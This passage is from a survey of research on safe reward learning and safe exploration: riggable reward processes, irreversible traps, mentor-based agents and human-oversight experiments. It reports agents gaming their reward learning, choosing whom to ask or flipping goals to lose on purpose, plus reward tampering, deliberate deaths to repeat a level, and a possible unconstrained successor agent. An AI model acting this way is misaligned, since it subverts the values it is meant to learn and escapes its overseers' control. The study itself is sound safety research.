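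Bill Hibbard proposed a design of this kind for powerful AI systems in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). In the first stage, the system only builds a model of the world, including the people in it, from a record of past interactions. In the second, a system acts on a utility function derived from those people's values. To be useful, the record has to show the effects of actions, but the first-stage system isn't allowed to act. In Hibbard's design, many safer, human-level AI systems act in its place.

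Designers can also limit a system to data that already exists, such as books, films or a year of video from the living room. This stops the system from pressuring people to give convenient answers. A large enough collection might teach it about fires, thefts and funerals, so that it doesn't have to learn about them by experience.

But the records don't contain the situations that the robot's own actions later create, such as cleaning the windowsill around the vase. More video of the same room wouldn't help with these situations, just as Alice's robot wouldn't have learned about lava from more tests on grass and dirt.

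*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formalises the approach of learning first. The human and the robot take turns in a learning phase, and then the robot acts alone. Since it receives no more evidence, its best policy is to maximise reward under its average estimate of θ. Any error left after the learning phase is permanent. In the office example, the robot that settled on 0.25 would lose her 4.1 points in every further round.

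A robot can reduce this risk by tracking what its records didn't cover, as in inverse reward design. It can also hand unfamiliar cases to a mentor, an approach that can have formal guarantees. Either way, it keeps learning, or at least asking, after it starts to act.

### Learners that influence what they learn

A robot that acts while it is still learning its reward function may be able to influence which one it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent for career advice. The child will become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the goal recommended by the first parent it asks. Banking is easier, so a child with the banker's goal earns 10 points and one with the doctor's goal earns 1.

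If a child learns its goal by asking a parent, and the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, which means that the reward function the agent can expect to learn depends on its policy. A child that maximises expected reward asks the mother, because it then earns 9 points as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. It does this even though asking her rather than the father loses a point under either goal, so it accepts a guaranteed loss to get an easier goal.

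Now suppose each parent's answer is an independent coin toss between "banker" and "doctor". Each goal has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't make either goal more likely, and the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because if the tosses come out so that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on whom it asks.

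If the parents always agree, the answer is a fact about the world, and asking either one only reveals it. The process is then uninfluenceable, meaning that the probabilities of the reward functions depend only on what the agent has found out about its environment. The off-switch game is also uninfluenceable, because the action's value to the human is fixed before the robot asks.

An influenceable process can cause trouble even when it is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black according to a coin toss. Its intended goal is for its own side to win, but before the toss it can reverse that goal to a win for the other side. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is 50% either way. The program does best by reversing its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

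They also trained agents in a small grid where the child could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, losing 0.1 points per step. The correct goal was whatever the mother would say, but until the agent asked, it counted each goal as 50% likely, even when it knew what the answer would be. When it knew that she would say "banker", it still walked over to ask, and ended with 9.5 points instead of the 9.9 it could have earned by going straight to the money. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it asked neither and took the money, which it valued at 4.9 points. Under the correct goal this earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

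The robot stopped asking about the papers because it expected the answer to make no difference, whereas this agent refused to ask in order to avoid an answer it could already predict. A smaller penalty per question would make the robot ask again but wouldn't change the agent's behaviour.

When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points but earned only 2.45 by the mother's standard. An agent that went to the mother earned 5.0.

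Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. The designer picks a default policy and defines the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope within the next hour can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by doing so. In the grid, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother. The counterfactual agent went directly to the money or the stethoscope when it already knew her answer, and asked her when it didn't.

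In theory, this works for any learning process, but someone has to choose the default policy and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in a way the agent can apply. The agent also has to infer what would have happened under a policy it didn't follow. People lose some freedom to change their minds, too. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the owner's reward function is whatever she would have told the robot on its first morning, the robot can't profit by manipulating her afterwards. But if she comes to care about something new a year later, her correction counts only as evidence of what she would have said that morning.

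## Theory: learning when a single mistake cannot be undone

If the robot shreds the only copy of a will, the owner can correct the robot afterwards, and it may never shred another, but the will is still gone. Neither Amin and colleagues' limit on mistakes nor the later limits on total loss account for such irreversible harm.

### Why the usual guarantees fail

Algorithms that learn by acting often come with a proof that their average regret per step falls to zero. They typically try everything and keep what works, relying on a long run to make up for any early loss. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions where this approach fails. Action a earns 1 point per step. Action b leads to a state where the agent earns nothing ever again, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second possible world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which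 world it is in can find out only by taking an action that may lead to the trap, so no algorithm does well in both.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, by returning the agent to its starting state after each episode, or by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from wherever it has ended up. By the last standard, an agent in a trap behaves perfectly, since every action there earns zero reward. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed in these ways for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they come across, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery.

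An average can also hide a near-certain disaster, because the chances of surviving each step multiply. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, it must keep the risk to about 1 in 100,000 per step.

It is also not enough for the risk to shrink over time. Suppose it is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. The chance of surviving T steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/(T + 1). Over 1,000 steps, the average risk is only 0.65% per step, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is 0.1%. Both figures fall towards zero as the run gets longer.

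### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build a model around this product. By "catastrophe" they mean any irreparable harm, including a car crash or a serious medical error. At each step, the agent sees a situation x and either picks an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent's regret over T steps is

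(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

A regret of 0.02 means the agent is two percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe at some point in the run. The agent should bring this total, not just the average per step, close to zero, and should need the mentor less and less.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. What counts as a catastrophe depends on the owner's values, but the agent doesn't have to infer those values. It behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are, so a single proof covers every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

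The main assumption is that the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. If x and x′ are two situations, then in x

|payoff of the mentor's action for x − payoff of her action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Reusing the mentor's answer for one document on another adds a risk of at most the constant L times the distance between them. If L is 0.1 and the documents are 0.01 apart, the added risk is at most 0.1 percentage points.

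This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose share of questions falls to zero, there are problems in which its regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent almost certainly will not. Their proof divides a line of situations into sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one. Which action is safe follows no pattern across sections, so the agent cannot learn about one section by asking about another.

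Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. No wrong action carries a risk above 1 in 20,000. But the agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess in those. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a pattern that it can learn. The agent has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is not too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension. Like the alignment dimension of Hanneke and colleagues, it is the largest number of cases in which every pattern of yes-or-no choices is possible. In the example above, the VC dimension is 10,000, one for each section, and it has to keep rising as the runs get longer. Plaut and colleagues prove that if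 the VC dimension has a fixed limit and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero as T grows. If the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, has a fixed limit, this holds even when an adversary chooses the situations.

Their agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it whenever the candidate disagrees with one of the mentor's answers. At each step it draws a policy according to these weights and looks up the action that policy recommends. It checks whether the mentor took the same action in a similar enough earlier situation. If she did, the agent acts, and otherwise it asks her. A robot about to shred a sheet of paper must therefore find a similar sheet that its owner shredded. Sheets that she filed don't count, however similar they are. The agent also occasionally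 asks at random, to keep testing its candidate policies.

The weights limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the check limits how much risk each disagreement can add. If the agent disagrees 20 times and each disagreement adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, the total is at most two percentage points. The longer the agent will run, the stricter its standard for "close enough" must be from the first day.

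The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions in which the agent compares situations. The table leaves out all constants and logarithms, so it only shows how quickly the results improve as the run gets longer.

| Dimensions n | Share of steps spent asking, over a million steps | Extra risk of catastrophe, over a million steps | How much longer the run must be to halve the share of questions |
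|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 64 times |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 1,024 times |
| 5 | 53% | 28% | 4.2 million times |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 4.4 trillion times |

### What counts as similar

The measure of distance is part of the representation in the robot's initial goal structure. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use spots on an X-ray to show why it matters in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, an agent that compared spots by size alone would treat two very different cases as nearly the same.

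Suppose copying the mentor's decision from one spot to the other adds 50 percentage points of risk. Then L is at least 5 per millimetre, and to keep the added risk below 0.1 percentage points, the agent can copy decisions only between spots within 0.0002 mm of each other. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, no value of L is large enough, so the proof no longer applies, but the agent keeps acting as before.

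Two sealed envelopes in the living room may look identical to the robot, although one contains an advertisement and the other a will. The owner shreds the advertisement. When the robot later finds the will, it matches it closely to the advertisement and shreds it without asking. More answers from the owner make this worse, because every advertisement she shreds provides another match.

Plaut and colleagues note that their agent doesn't need to know which description of the situation makes local generalization true, only that some description does. But it still has to measure distances in that description. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. We think this requirement moves much of the original difficulty into the distance measure, because a robot can tell which differences matter to its owner only if it already knows something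 about her values. The agent can run without knowing L, but its regret grows in proportion to L, so a designer who doesn't know L can't work out how much risk remains.

### When actions change what happens next

The agent in the 2024 paper only has to avoid catastrophe, and the proof compares it with the mentor on the same sequence of situations. In a real house, the robot's actions determine which situations it meets, and it also has to be useful. The 2025 paper covers this case by starting the mentor and the agent in the same state, running each separately for T steps, and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor reaches a state that gives 1 point per step forever and the agent reaches one that gives nothing, the agent's regret is T − 1 points. There are no resets, and the number of possible states can be infinite. Local generalization now also applies to transitions between states.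 If the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the next state may change by at most L times the distance between the current state and the similar one.

The same kind of agent works here unchanged. The guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function at once, so it also holds if "catastrophe" means being diverted to states that the mentor would have avoided. An agent that is rarely diverted in this way visits states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor and collects nearly the same reward. Plaut and colleagues prove that its regret is at most about T times its regret in the catastrophe model.

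The average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, again ignoring constants, that is about 3% for one dimension and 53% for ten. Plaut and colleagues describe these limits as only barely better than no progress when n is large. They expect recordings of the mentor's behaviour to help, since the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation. A week of watching the owner tidy could supply them. But this agent learns only what the mentor does, so nothing in the method leads it to do better than she would.

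### Learning without a mentor

As the number of AI systems grows, it may be impractical to give each one a human supervisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain, which always scores zero. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and in each new situation it either follows this policy or abstains. Following the policy earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. The agent sees a noisy reward when it follows the policy and learns nothing when it abstains.

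If the agent acts in the first round whatever the situation, its expected loss can be infinite. This happens when the reward falls steadily with distance from the familiar cases and remote situations are so common that the average distance is infinite. Algorithms that begin by trying every option once have this problem. But caution can't help if every situation is remote. The policy might earn 1 point each time or lose a huge amount, and the agent can find out which only by risking that loss.

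Liaw and Plaut let their agent act only within a distance of ln T from the familiar centre. The agent divides this region into small cubes and acts in each one until the rewards there are clearly negative on average, after which it abstains in that cube. It therefore learns from mistakes, but the limit on distance keeps each one small. With L = 1 and a million steps, the region has a radius of about 14, so a single mistake loses at most about 14 points in a run where up to a million are at stake.

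They prove that the average regret per step falls to zero if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The upper bound on total regret has two parts, one of order T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) and one for the benefits the agent gives up by abstaining outside the region. An agent that always abstains gives up at most 1 point per step. Even with one dimension and all constants set to 1, the first part averages less than 1 point per step only after about 25 million steps.

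The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe. That holds for a letter on the table, but not for the toy train that needed a fresh battery or for a surgical robot halfway through an operation. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no loss in their model is permanent in an absolute sense, because any fixed loss becomes negligible over a long enough run.

### Agents with a prior over possible worlds

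Earlier work on traps gave the agent a prior instead of a measure of distance. Kosoy's agent starts with N hypotheses, which it considers equally likely. Each one describes how the world works and how an advisor behaves, and one of them must be true. The world has a finite number of states. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state she has at least a small probability of taking the best action.

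From time to time, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't yet ruled out. If not, the agent lets her act instead. An action that passes this check must be safe, because she never enters traps.

This agent can end up performing much better than its advisor, who may take the best action only 1% of the time. If it plans about a million steps ahead, with at most 1 point at stake per step, it loses on the order of 32,000 points in total and delegates on the order of 32 times. Both figures leave out factors that grow roughly with N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so going from ten hypotheses to a thousand multiplies them by at least a thousand. In the simple Bayesian count, where no observation could do harm, the number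 of observations grew only with log N. Kosoy's agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so there is a small chance that it drops the true one and then enters a trap.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many hypotheses about the world, as long as they can be listed one by one, and let what happens next depend on the entire history. The true hypothesis must again have a prior probability above zero. The agent gathers its most probable hypotheses until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these hypotheses. It hands the decision to a mentor if she seems likely to do sufficiently better, or if every option is worth zero in the worst case. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the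 probability that it asks her falls to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, such as the first fire in the house, the agent has both the true model of the world and a second model that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until there is a fire, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the second less probable relative to the first. If β is high enough to include the second model, starting a fire is worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. This kind of ambiguity usually makes it harder to learn what someone wants, but here it keeps the agent cautious.

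The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world, and c is the prior of the second model divided by w. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, β has to be 99.999999999% for a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent's probability for the true world has time to rise. If that probability reaches 50%, a β of 99.9995% is enough for the same guarantee.

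Designers don't have to define bad events, as they would to forbid them directly. But the theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, and it stops applying to an event once it has happened. Cohen and Hutter also give no figure for how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how often it asks her before then.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect by widening the range of rewards the agent thinks possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large loss, −L. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects to stay near the top of this wider range, so trying anything new could bring a large loss for little gain. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor policy takes over.

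If the agent assigns probability p to losing L at every step from now on, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, the mentor therefore takes over by the time p reaches 0.2%. The agent's prior covers every environment that a program can generate, including ones that run as usual until some event E and then go as badly as possible. These environments have more weight if a short program can detect E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause E if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects E and C is a constant whose value they don't give.

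The protection doesn't end the first time a mentor causes E. If L is 1,000 times this minimum, the mentors have to cause E 36 times before the agent's own policy can do so. Unlike the guarantee in Cohen and Hutter's paper, this one doesn't depend on the prior probability of the true world.

The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times, so that it can learn from them. Its regret relative to the best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T steps, so its average regret per step falls to zero, but this can take a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the paper's schedule, random handovers alone leave the mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth.

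Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L needed, and a larger L makes the agent more hesitant. In Ebtekar and Cohen's analysis, the expected number of safety handovers is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where γ is the discount factor and w is again the prior probability of the true world. For L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a w of one in a million, the limit is about 1.4 million handovers over the agent's life. The prior matters much less here, because making w a thousand times smaller raises the limit by only half.

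The representation matters for this agent too. "A letter has gone into the shredder" is a short description for a robot that already has the concepts of letters and shredders. A program that recognises the same event from raw camera images would be much longer, and L would have to be astronomically larger. An event such as "the owner has lost something she would have wanted to keep" may have no short description at all.

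Ebtekar and Cohen list further problems. The agent avoids good surprises along with bad ones, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. Nobody can build the agent as described, because no computer can calculate its predictions exactly. Cohen and Hutter's agent is computable if it considers only worlds that a program can simulate within a set amount of time, but it is still far too slow unless these worlds are very simple. Both teams hope for practical approximations, which would need new evidence that they are safe.

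### What the mentor has to get right

The mentor in these models shows what she would do, which is less demanding than approving or vetoing the robot's proposals. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may not recognise a plan that leads to disaster, even if she would never carry it out herself. For example, an owner who opens every envelope before shredding it won't destroy a will, but she might approve a robot's proposal to shred a pile of sealed envelopes that contains one.

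In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, the guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so it does not protect against her own mistakes. If she has forgotten that her passport is in the stack and would have shredded it herself, the robot can shred it too without incurring any regret. A mentor with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe per step has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without one, and an agent that matches her does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be best to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

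The mentor also has to be quick, because all of these models assume that she answers or takes over before anything else happens. A car at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres while a person takes five seconds to look up and understand the situation. If the car can't stop safely in that time, its request for help comes too late.

Finally, a mentor who takes over has to start from whatever situation the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their guarantee depends on mentors never causing a bad event, even when they inherit a situation that other policies created. For example, an owner who has never let a pan catch fire may not know what to do when the robot hands her a pan that is about to ignite.

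## Simulated experiments: harm during training and the human effort needed to prevent it

Simulation lets researchers measure how often a robot would do harm, such as burning its owner's letters, without harming a real person. They can count every harmful event, restart the world and change one condition at a time, but they have to decide beforehand which events are harmful. If they haven't listed the destruction of a will, a simulated robot can shred one without it being counted. These experiments therefore measure how well a method prevents harm that the researchers already know about.

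Most of them compare the method with ordinary reinforcement learning by trial and error.

### A person who can block an action

In 2017, agents learned Atari games by losing repeatedly. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn a game without a single catastrophe. A game character's death does no real harm, so they chose certain events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the agent's paddle near the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

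One of the researchers watched each game in slow motion for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the "Blocker", then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from 5,000 to 100 per million frames but did not eliminate them. The choice of catastrophes made the task easier, because a person could avert all of them at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have met this condition, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

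Saunders and colleagues also tested an agent that still lost points for every catastrophe after the first phase but was not blocked from causing one. In Pong, the penalty was larger than the most it could earn in a whole game. The agent usually stayed away from the bottom of the screen but never stopped going there altogether. The cause seems to have been forgetting. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen no longer receives the penalty, and further training gradually erases what it learned. In one agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of taking the catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%. The mistake bound of Amin and colleagues doesn't cover this kind of forgetting, because their agent never readmits a candidate it has discarded.

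The failure in Road Runner had a different cause. The agent could repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second, by dying at the right moment, so it gained from any death that the Blocker failed to prevent. An early version of the Blocker worked well for 16 million frames. Then the agent found that it could run along the very top of the screen, wait in the corner and let its pursuer, the Coyote, kill it there. The Blocker's training data presumably contained too few similar examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in that data, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

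### How the hours of watching add up

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

watching time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe. The Blocker needed 120 of these examples, which works out to about 4.4 hours of watching. Attempts were this frequent only because an untrained agent keeps trying the forbidden action. After 200,000 frames of training, the agent tried it only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching round the clock. Starting with a more careful agent therefore reduces the number of attempted catastrophes but makes the Blocker much slower to train, because any learner is slowed down when informative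 situations are rare.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge. A person would need at least a year to watch all those frames. Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the person back only when the agent nears unfamiliar territory. Agents in the theory of asking a mentor seek help in much the same way, and in both cases the agent may mistake a new danger for something familiar.

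Work on real robots has since confirmed the concern about labour. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call the person who has to stay alert a bottleneck, because fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely robots can train. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses a learned model for much of this work. The model detects when a robot has stopped making progress and steers it towards situations that proved useful in earlier interventions. This raised success rates on real manipulation tasks and substantially reduced the number of human interventions. But wasted time was a much bigger problem than catastrophes in these tasks, so the results give little evidence about preventing rare disasters. A follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), still keeps a person as a safety backstop.

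People also intervene inconsistently. In *GAINS* (2026), the robot estimates a range of outcomes for each action and compares actions by the bad end of that range, which is a milder form of the worst-case rule. This reduced unsafe exploration compared with earlier ways of learning from interventions, both in simulation and on two real robots.

### Asking before acting or comparing afterwards

An agent can ask for help instead of having a person watch everything. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) combines two kinds of human input. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent stops, proposes two actions and asks its human "parent" to choose the better one or reject both. At other times, the agent records short clips of its behaviour and later asks the parent to compare them. Either way, the agent learns which actions the parent prefers, without inferring a reward function.

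One setting controls how soon the agent stops asking questions. At the default value, it always asks when it first meets a new kind of surroundings. It then asks half the time after one question there, and a quarter of the time after two. At the cautious value, it still asks 90% of the time after ten.

Frye and Feige tested this in a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. They trained each variant from scratch 1,000 times, each time until it learned the best policy. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

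| Variant | Deaths during training | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 ± 700 | none | none |
| Comparisons only | 47 ± 14 | none | 51 ± 13 |
| Both, default setting | 15 ± 7 | 25 ± 5 | 6 ± 5 |
| Both, cautious setting | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 49 ± 8 | 0 |

In these experiments, the number of observations an agent needed was almost no guide to the harm done while it collected them. The agent that only made comparisons and the cautious agent both needed roughly 50 answers, but the first died 47 times and the cautious agent less than once, because it got its answers before it acted. The default setting needed 18 fewer answers than the cautious one and led to about 14 more deaths, or 0.8 deaths per answer saved.

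The parent in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward function and never made a mistake. Frye and Feige say that tests with real people in more complicated environments are still needed. A world with more than a few dozen squares would also contain many more kinds of surroundings to ask the parent about.

They chose to learn a policy because comparisons can leave a dangerous error undetected in a learned reward function. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for pushing a box irreversibly into a corner. The short route takes five steps and pushes the box into the corner, for a total of 0. The safe route takes seven steps and earns 1. If the learned reward is 1 point too low at every step, the totals become −5 and −6, and the agent takes the short route. Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal this error, because it lowers both clips'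 scores by the same amount. The error changes the agent's choice here because the task ends at the goal, so the two routes differ in length.

An agent that only follows a parent's preferences might never do better than the parent. Frye and Feige addressed this by having the agent submit increasingly long clips, so that the parent could see the benefits of a move without having thought of it. In a simulated garden, the parent's own routine watered about two plants per episode. After 1,000 comparisons at each of four clip lengths, the agent came close to the maximum of more than five. In another test, agents already parented in 20 or 40 grids needed fewer answers to learn ten new grids. A manufacturer could therefore do most of the teaching before a robot enters anyone's home.

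### Judging imagined behaviour

A person can also judge situations that have never happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that first trains a model of how the environment works. It then uses this model to make up behaviour, asks a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains a reward model on the labels. It looks for four kinds of imagined behaviour: behaviour the reward model is uncertain about, behaviour it rates highly, behaviour it rates as very bad, and behaviour unlike any it has seen. The highly rated behaviour is useful because it can show the user that the reward model gives high reward to something she doesn't want.

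In one test, the agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started beside the goal in training and beside the trap in the final test. Two comparison agents learned only from feedback on places they had visited in training, which almost never included the trap. Their reward models detected none of the unsafe positions, and the agents failed 75% of the time in the final test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe position before the agent had entered one, and the agent never fell into the trap.

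Simulated users answered all the questions, and the researchers had arranged the square to favour imagined examples. The method also did best in the square when its questions could cover any position, including those the agent couldn't have reached from where it started in training. In a car-racing game, where the agent saw images, the method did best when the imagined drives followed the model's predictions exactly. If the model were poor, the drives shown to the user would then include events that can't happen, or leave out ones that can.

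Reddy and colleagues trained the model of the environment on random behaviour in the real environment, which may have led to unsafe states. They point out that one model can be reused for many later tasks, and that designers could train it on safe demonstrations instead.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the second option with real people. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge, and saw only the view from a camera at its position. Twenty contractors explored the platform for a total of 160 hours to provide data for a model of the world. One contractor at a time then watched clips generated by this model and drew a curve for each, showing how good every moment was. They rated 700 clips in 10 hours, so in this experiment learning how the world works took sixteen times as much human effort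 as learning what people wanted. The agent's performance seemed to level off after about 250 clips, whereas the model of the world kept improving with more data.

The standard learner fell off the edge more than 900 times in training, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on platform size, and all of them were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. But the standard learner collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

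Rahtz and colleagues then repeated the training without any of the recordings that contained a fall. The finished agent was about as safe as before. It could learn to avoid the edge without seeing a fall because the contractors had given low scores to positions close to it. Many dangers have no surrounding zone that can be scored low in this way. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, for example, does no damage until it opens its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues suggest training such a robot with plastic cups, in the hope that what it learns will carry over to porcelain ones.

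The method also assumes that people can recognise dangerous situations. The contractors could, because their instructions told them to give negative scores near the edge. In a second environment, two movable blocks controlled the reward signal, and the standard learner pushed them apart to get a permanently high reward. The ReQueST agent mostly left the blocks alone, because the contractors had marked contact with them as bad. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways to interfere with their reward that no person would notice.

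Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that ReQueST keeps the user waiting while it computes each new batch of imagined behaviour. Their method shortens the questioning by letting a person play inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, deliberately visiting dangerous states. A person then compares pairs of clips from these sessions and can add a reason, for example that the car in one clip went onto the grass. A preference with a safety reason counts for more than one without. In car-racing tests with real users, playing took much less computing time than the other ways of producing clips. The safety reasons made the finished agent avoid the dangers that users had named, but sometimes worsened its performance or other aspects of safety.

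### What a better start is worth

The methods so far mostly begin each task with no knowledge of what people want. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) measures how much a reward model gains from earlier training on related tasks. A simulated robot arm learns from comparisons between two short clips. Before the arm starts a new task, its reward model trains on ten others, such as opening windows and pushing blocks. This training is meant to produce starting values that can be adapted quickly with a few new comparisons. After each round of comparisons, the model is reset to those starting values and fitted again to all the comparisons so far.

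On six new tasks, the arm generally did as well as an earlier method, PEBBLE, while using one-twentieth as many comparisons. PEBBLE had needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, so one-twentieth was 1,250. With the smaller number, PEBBLE learned nothing useful. In another test, where a simulated animal had to run at an unfamiliar speed, the pretrained model needed about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE was still far behind after 1,000.

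In the simple Bayesian count, making the prior a thousand times more favourable saved only 15 observations. We suspect that most of the larger saving here comes from a better representation, because a network that has already learned what gripping and pushing look like has less left to learn. But the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of a better prior.

The pretraining used 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, or 1.5 million in total. If every new task saved as many comparisons as drawer opening did, it would take about 63 new tasks to save as many as the pretraining used (our calculation). But a program generated the 1.5 million answers from known reward functions, so no person had to give them.

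With fewer questions to answer, real people could take part. Four users each gave 48 comparisons to teach a simulated arm to reach a hidden target, and all four got better results with the pretrained model than with PEBBLE. The results got worse when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. People also struggled with the questions the algorithm ranked as most informative, because the two clips often looked identical.

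Pretraining sometimes hindered learning. The robot could close a door by slamming its arm into it, but the pretrained reward model favoured taking hold of the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would be better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

Hejna and Sadigh counted the questions their robot asked, but didn't measure harm. A robot that needs a twentieth of the answers doesn't necessarily take a twentieth of the bad actions, because it also acts between rounds of questions. In the tests with people, they lengthened the training between rounds. This was safe because the robot learned in simulation, including for the tasks they later tried on a real arm.

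### Learning a safety rule from many people

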